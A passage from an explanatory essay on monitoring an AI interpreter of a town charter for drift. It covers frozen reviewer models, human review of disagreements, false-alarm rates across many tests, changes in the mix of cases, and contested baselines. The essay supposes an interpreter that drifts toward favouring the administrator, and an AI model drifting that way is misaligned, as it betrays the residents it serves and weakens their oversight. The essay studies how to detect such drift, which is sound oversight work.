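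A biased reviewer can help detect movement if its bias stays the same. Suppose a frozen reviewer always reads the charter a little too broadly. If it agreed with nearly all of the interpreter's rulings in the second year and now finds many of the new ones too broad, the interpreter has probably moved. The town would need benchmark cases to find out whether the interpreter was right in the second year, and it can also use them to test the reviewers.

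The town could also instruct one reviewer to read the charter narrowly and another to read it broadly, then send the cases they disagree on to people. Human reviewers are less likely than another AI model to have exactly the interpreter's faults, though they have biases too. Cisco's annotators, for example, sometimes reacted to alarming words without applying the written definition.

### False alarms and a changing mix of cases

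False alarms become likely when a watchdog runs many tests, even if each test has only a 5 per cent chance of one. If it tests 20 clauses of the charter in a year and none has drifted, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 64 per cent, assuming the tests are independent. After a few false alarms, residents may stop listening to the watchdog. The administrator could also use a false alarm to discredit an interpreter that had ruled against her.

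The watchdog could make each test stricter. To keep the overall risk of a false alarm near 5 per cent, it would have to allow each test a risk of 0.25 per cent, which would raise the number of rulings needed in the first example from 136 to about 289. It would usually be better to respond to an alarm by running a second test with new cases. If the two tests are independent and each has a 5 per cent risk, a clause that has not drifted will fail both about once in 400 times.

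A change in the cases can also look like drift. If the administrator learns from her defeats and brings only stronger claims, the interpreter may properly grant 40 per cent of them instead of 30. The greater danger is that such a change hides drift. If she grows bolder and brings weaker claims, an interpreter that still grants 30 per cent of them may be drifting in her favour.

Having both versions decide the same cases avoids this problem, because they face the same mix. But an old set of cases gradually becomes less relevant. If most new disputes concern forecasts and chemical leaks, outsiders will learn little about the interpreter's current rulings from a test made up of flood cases. They should therefore also give recent cases to the frozen version.

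### Disagreement about the baseline

Every measurement of drift needs a starting point, and people will disagree about which to use. The interpreter's first rulings are convenient, but they may be unusual. Epstein, Quinn and colleagues (2019), in *On the Perils of Drawing Inferences about Supreme Court Justices*, describe a similar debate about whether a justice's first term predicts her later votes. One researcher found that most justices were less stable in their first year than in the rest of their careers. Others thought this instability was too uncommon to matter generally, and a third study found that about half of the justices had needed time to settle in. If an interpreter's early rulings are odd because it had no precedents to read, its later move to a sounder reading could look like drift.

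Benchmark cases let observers measure drift from the text rather than from the early rulings, but someone still has to interpret the text to write them. A resident who reads the clause in light of its purpose may object that anyone who bases the benchmarks on the ordinary meaning of "imminent" has already assumed he is wrong, and data cannot settle that disagreement.

The town can at least argue about the benchmarks early. If residents vote on them when they adopt the charter, they will not yet know whom each answer will help. They can leave out cases they cannot agree on, though nobody will then be able to prove drift on those points.

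They could also keep two sets of benchmarks, one for the narrowest reading of the clause that a reasonable person could defend and one for the broadest. The infection ruling would fail the narrow set but might pass the broad one, so residents would keep disputing it. The forecast ruling should fail both, provided the sets include a case about a forecast.
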